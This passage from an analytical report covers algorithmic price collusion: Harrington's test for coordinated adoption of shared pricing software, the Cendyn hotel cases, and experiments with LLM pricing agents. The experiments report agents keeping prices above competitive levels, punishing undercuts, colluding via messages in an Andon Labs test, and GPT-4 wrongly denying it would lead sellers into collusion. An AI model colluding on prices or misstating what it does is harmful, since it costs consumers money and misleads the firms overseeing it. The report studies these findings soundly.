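Many competitors may buy from the same supplier simply because its software is good. Harrington therefore looks for a way to tell whether they agreed to adopt it together. The adopters' average price should rise with the share of firms that adopt if they coordinated, but shouldn't depend on that share if each firm decided alone.

The prediction comes from how a supplier makes money. Unlike a firm that writes software for its own use, a supplier wants to profit from selling it. A customer will pay at most the difference between its profit with the software and without it. In Harrington's model, the software's legitimate advantage is that it can follow changes in demand that firms can't follow by themselves.

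Suppose each firm decides independently whether to adopt the software, and the supplier designs it to charge more than the competitive price on average. Adopters' profits rise, but a firm that refuses the software gains even more because it can undercut all the adopters. This makes the software less valuable to each customer, so the supplier has to lower its fee. The supplier earns more by keeping the average price at the competitive level and making prices respond more strongly to demand.

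If the firms agree to adopt the software only together, a firm can no longer refuse it and undercut expensive rivals, because its refusal leaves everyone without the software. The supplier can then maximise the adopters' joint profit, as the manager of a cartel would. As more firms take part, fewer outsiders are left to undercut them, and the supplier sets a higher price.

A numerical illustration, with invented values that Harrington uses for a graph, gives an idea of the difference. Each firm sells

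$$a - bp + gP$$

units, where p is its own price, P is its rivals' average price, and a is the strength of demand, which varies. The average of a is μ, and each unit costs c to supply. The average competitive price is

$$\frac{\mu + bc}{2b-g}.$$

With b = 1, g = 0.75, c = 10 and μ = 100, this is 88. Harrington's formulas then give these average prices:

| Share of firms adopting | Adopters, deciding alone | Adopters, coordinating | Non-adopters, if adopters coordinate |
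|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88 | 97 | 89 |
| 50% | 88 | 113 | 94 |
| 75% | 88 | 142 | 105 |

In the middle row, at average demand, a coordinating adopter earns about 6,650 and a firm outside the agreement earns about 7,020. A firm deciding alone would therefore pay about 370 less for software that set an average price of 113 than for software that set one of 88. The higher price makes sense for the supplier only if customers can't leave the agreement and undercut the others.

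To apply the test, an investigator would compare adopters' prices across places or periods with different adoption rates. Harrington also proposes a version that needs no market prices. The investigator feeds different levels of demand into the software and checks how its prices change as the adoption rate rises. If firms adopted independently, a higher adoption rate should raise prices when demand is above average and lower them when it is below. If they coordinated, it should raise prices at nearly all levels of demand.

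### How far the test can be trusted

The model assumes similar firms and a simple form of demand, and Harrington accepts that other models might not support the test. Even if the model is right, the data could hide an agreement if high-cost firms adopt first, because adopters' average price may then be highest while few firms have adopted. A sample drawn mostly from periods of strong demand could make independent adopters appear to be colluding, because in those periods the software's prices rise as more firms adopt it. The test would also miss an agreement among all firms in the market, including any that don't use the software, because the average price would then be at the monopoly level whatever the adoption rate. Harrington treats a positive result as circumstantial evidence to be considered alongside other evidence, and it wouldn't show which adopters had taken part.

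A supplier that knew about the test could redesign its software to pass. Harrington replies that the redesign would make the software less profitable for the colluding firms and so reduce the supplier's fee. The test would probably remain somewhat effective for that reason, though a supplier that feared prosecution might accept the lower fee.

Harrington calls the German study a "proof of concept" for the test, because adopters charged more where more stations had adopted the software. Interpreted literally, a positive result would mean that the stations had agreed to adopt it, but Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or their suppliers. Harrington also notes that the test can't apply to a market of two firms, because coordinated adoption there means that both firms adopt, so the share of adopters never varies.

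A more basic difficulty is that the software in Harrington's model sets prices according to demand and doesn't learn from rivals' behaviour. If stations had independently bought different programs that then learned to collude, margins would also have risen once every station in a market had adopted one. The test can separate coordinated from independent adoption only if an investigator has already ruled out that kind of learning, which nobody has done in Germany.

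Harrington discloses that, after starting work on the paper, he was retained by a defendant in litigation over such software, a private case about hotels' use of a data analytics company. According to the paper, nobody funded the study, and no client reviewed it or had the right to. Its argument could help either side, since it offers plaintiffs a form of evidence but also implies that average prices stay at the competitive level when firms adopt the same software independently.

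### The hotel cases

Two American appeals courts have reached different results on claims that casino hotels fixed room rates through software from the same company, Cendyn. Guests in Las Vegas brought *Gibson v. Cendyn*, but on appeal they dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued only that the hotels' separate software licences had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025. It said the law "requires a causal link between a contested agreement and an anticompetitive restraint" (quoted in MLex's *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed*, 2025), and it found no such link in the licences. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), decided in July 2026, revived a case from Atlantic City in which guests did allege an agreement among the hotels. According to the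 complaint, the hotels gave the software private data on prices and occupancy, the software used their combined data to recommend rates, and the hotels accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations. Room rates rose even as occupancy fell, although an empty room also means fewer gamblers in the casino. The court found an agreement plausible enough for the case to proceed, but the guests still have to prove it. The different claims explain much of the difference in outcome, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees courts converging on the same test, which is whether plaintiffs allege that competitors pooled private data. Both cases concern shared software, so neither court had to decide whether firms break the law when programs they adopted independently learn to collude.

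## Experiments with language models that set prices

Large language models make it more plausible that separately adopted programs could reach high prices by themselves. Plain Q-learning would need more than a century of hourly price changes. Language models, however, are already trained on a vast amount of text, including textbook accounts of competition, and a firm can instruct one in a paragraph of plain language. In the experiments below, two such models usually settle on a price within 300 periods, or less than two weeks of hourly changes. This mostly answers the objection that learning is too slow, but the agents may still fail to coordinate when they differ, and firms may not let them set prices.

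### One period of an experiment

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, set the pattern that most later experiments follow. They revised the paper in August 2026. Their market is the one Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning, with two sellers, a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-monopoly price of 1.92. A separate language-model pricing agent acts for each seller. One period runs as follows:

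1. The agent receives its instructions, which are to maximise the firm's profit in the long run. They include the unit cost and a price that no customer would exceed.
2. It sees up to 100 past periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It also sees the plans and insights it wrote down last time, because the model otherwise remembers nothing between periods.
3. It writes out its reasoning, new plans and insights, and a price.
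4. A demand formula, which the agents never see, turns the two prices into sales and profits.

The agents can communicate only through their prices. Nobody tells them that the rival is also a program, and the instructions don't mention cooperation or retaliation.

### Prices and prompts

Fish and colleagues did their main runs in December 2023 and January 2024 with a 2023 version of GPT-4. It was the only one of the five models they tried that reliably found the best price when it was the sole seller. They then ran the two-seller market 21 times with each of two prompts, which differ by a few lines. The "profit prompt" includes an instruction not to do anything that undermines profitability. The "volume prompt" includes encouragement to try risky experiments and a statement that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

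Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the volume prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, and each firm earned 28.6 per period, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price, a profit gain of about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Agents with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more, so the volume prompt did not supply missing knowledge.

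A manager could therefore raise prices unintentionally through wording that looks harmless. Asking the model wouldn't help much either, because GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

In February 2026 they repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, a profit gain of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but on average it earned less than GPT-4 had earned even when given the volume prompt.

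Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the profit prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the volume prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive price. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the volume prompt, but the claim that both prompts produce supracompetitive prices did not hold for this model.

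Fish and colleagues also let demand vary at random and gave one seller a better product. Prices stayed above the competitive level in both cases. But the demand shocks moved total sales by only about 5 per cent at the monopoly price, so that test is weak evidence about markets with seasons, shortages or new products.

### Fear of a price war, and actual punishment

The plans that the GPT-4 agents wrote for themselves suggest a reason for the high prices. Of 239 sentences that mention a price war, 221 are about avoiding one. But a model's stated reasons may not determine its price, so Fish and colleagues tested the link. They rewound runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they used sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. The insights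 were erased in both tests, so erasing them can't explain both results.

This is good evidence that the agents set higher prices to avoid a price war, though the measured effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The planted sentence had the least effect on agents with the profit prompt, perhaps because they were already avoiding price wars.

To see whether the agents punish a rival for cutting its price, Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price responded to its rival's previous price. With the profit prompt, a rival's cut of 10 cents lowered the agent's next price by about 1 cent, and the effect then roughly halved each period. With the volume prompt, the same cut lowered it by about 0.2 cents. They consider these results consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

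The response is in the right direction but looks too weak to deter undercutting. In their market, a seller that cuts its price by 10 cents from the monopoly level for one period earns about 4.3 extra. It would then lose only about 1 in later periods if its rival responded as strongly as the agents did with the profit prompt. But this estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and an agent might react more strongly to a deliberate, deep cut. Garra's agents also reacted weakly at first, but their reaction lasted much longer, long enough by the same calculation to cancel the gain from undercutting. Over time, their reaction was about equally strong with both prompts, so it doesn't explain why the profit prompt led to higher prices.

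Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, counted responses to actual undercuts in markets with four sellers. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents cut their price in the period after a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time, Claude agents 18 per cent, and DeepSeek and GPT agents about 30 per cent. Once prices had settled, most agents tolerated a slightly cheaper rival.

Harrington does not appear to have commented publicly on these results, but he suggested one of the tests that Fish and colleagues ran, in which they told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. This preference should make a threat of future punishment less effective. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, but the instruction was vague. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave agents an explicit weight of zero on future profit, and two such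 agents settled at the competitive price.

Harrington's definition of collusion has also become less clear-cut. His 2018 definition requires a reward-punishment scheme that sustains high prices. The 2024 review he wrote with Abada, Lambin and Meylahn offers a deliberately broad provisional definition of algorithmic collusion, which covers supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce "without human design to produce those outcomes". Fish and colleagues use the 2024 definition, and their results fit it. The evidence that their results meet the 2018 definition is incomplete, though this is an inference from the experiments and Harrington has not made that judgement himself.

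### Agents that differ

Identical agents are convenient to study, but competing firms may choose different models and give them different data. Keppo and colleagues varied these features one at a time in a paper whose current version dates from January 2026. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, in the same two-seller market and ran each pairing ten times.

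| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One agent values only current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| One agent can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning program, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learning program, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% |

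The size of the model made little difference, but unequal patience or unequal data removed more than half of the price increase. Pairs that included a Q-learning program never settled within 1,000 periods.

A smaller check with GPT-5-mini makes the word "fragility" in the paper's title look too strong, because differences between the agents lowered prices but brought the firms closer to what a cartel would choose. Two identical patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price. Unequal patience lowered the average to 2.00 and unequal data lowered it to 2.09, still above the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the average price, the identical agents' profit gain would be only about 0.14, because they would lose so many customers, while the gain for agents with unequal patience would be about 0.97.

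### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Their percentages for three to five sellers, however, use the competitive price for two, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Solving the same demand formula for each number of sellers gives a fairer comparison:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Share of the distance to monopoly price |
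|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Four sellers therefore charged about 23 per cent above their competitive price, not the 11 per cent the paper reports. With five, prices never settled, and even the lowest price at the end averaged about 15 per cent above the competitive level. Adding sellers did weaken coordination, but it did not collapse with three, as Kühn described among people. Three language models reached the monopoly price, perhaps partly because it was a round number.

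Lee mixed model families in a market with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers in September 2026. Lee switched reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
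| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

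The figure for four GPT agents is negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that it cost both the firms and their customers money, not because the agents competed. Across all runs, the average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one agent of each kind was the only mixed market with clear evidence of less collusion than the average uniform market.

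The model that keeps prices high doesn't earn the most. In the markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini faced DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's profit advantage was 28 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts, the agent with the profit prompt also charged more and earned less than its rival. A firm that noticed this would have a reason to change its model or prompt, and prices might then fall.

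### How the agents find a common price

Lee's results also suggest how identical agents avoid the coordination problem. In all 220 cases for each model, Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Sellers in a uniform market therefore started at the same price and only had to stop cutting it before it fell too far. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) base a theory on the related idea that two sellers who rely on the same pre-trained model share its built-in bias.

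Kühn's argument concerns firms that have to find a common plan, and firms that use the same model may already share much of one. But Lee's agents entered a market with no past prices. A firm that adopted a language model in an existing market would start from its rivals' current prices, which may be competitive, and the agents would have to raise them together. A shared starting point can also be unprofitable. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all four sellers kept their prices at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

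### What the agents see and what they are told

The same model can compete or keep prices high depending on how a firm sets it up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The competitive price is close to cost, and most standard learning programs end up near it. Language models kept prices well above that level when they were given the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. Prices fell to near the competitive level when the models were given only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods. Consumers kept 15 per cent of the gains from trade in the first arrangement and 95 per cent in the second.

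To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market Calvano used and ran each version five times. Asking for a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. This agrees with Keppo and colleagues' result on unequal data and supports Ezrachi and Stucke's interest in limiting what pricing algorithms can see.

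Prices can still rise above the competitive level when an agent can't see its rival's price. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, such an agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The market price averaged 0.26, between the competitive level of about 0.11 and the ceiling of 0.36. Four agents with full information all reached the ceiling and stayed there, while mixed groups of three fell to roughly the competitive level. These were single runs, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

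Firms may also adopt language models for reasons unrelated to high prices. The agents that saw only summaries took 71 to 72 per cent of combined profits against four standard learning programs, mostly by undercutting them.

Since prompts affect prices so strongly, a prompt might also prevent collusion. Garra tried a warning that the market was being monitored, a hidden penalty for prices above the competitive level, and a third seller that priced at random around that level. With the profit prompt, the average price was 1.73 without intervention, 1.58 with the warning, 1.51 with the penalty and 1.33 with the extra seller. Each condition had only seven runs. The penalty draws on a 2005 model of cartels by Harrington, who didn't propose it for language models.

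Other attempts to prevent collusion with prompts gave very different results. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their prices fell to 1.04, barely above cost. But Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which agents chose quantities instead of prices. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it there, but outside enforcement did. Even if a prompt worked reliably, firms would have to use it, and they may have little reason to give up the profit.

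### Whether firms leave prices to language models

Some firms have started to use generative AI in pricing. Keppo and colleagues cite Delta's announcement that it uses the technology to determine part of its domestic fares, and Fish and colleagues add Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. These examples do not show that a language model sets the final price without supervision. Bichler and colleagues describe software suppliers' designs for retail agents in which an operator must approve price changes. Anthropic did give its model Claude authority over prices in Project Vend, but that was an experiment in a small real shop. Keppo and colleagues consider these uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

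Agents in real firms may also have more ways to communicate than the agents in these experiments. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models could communicate in other ways and did so to collude. Existing competition law is better suited to dealing with that kind of collusion than with silent coordination.
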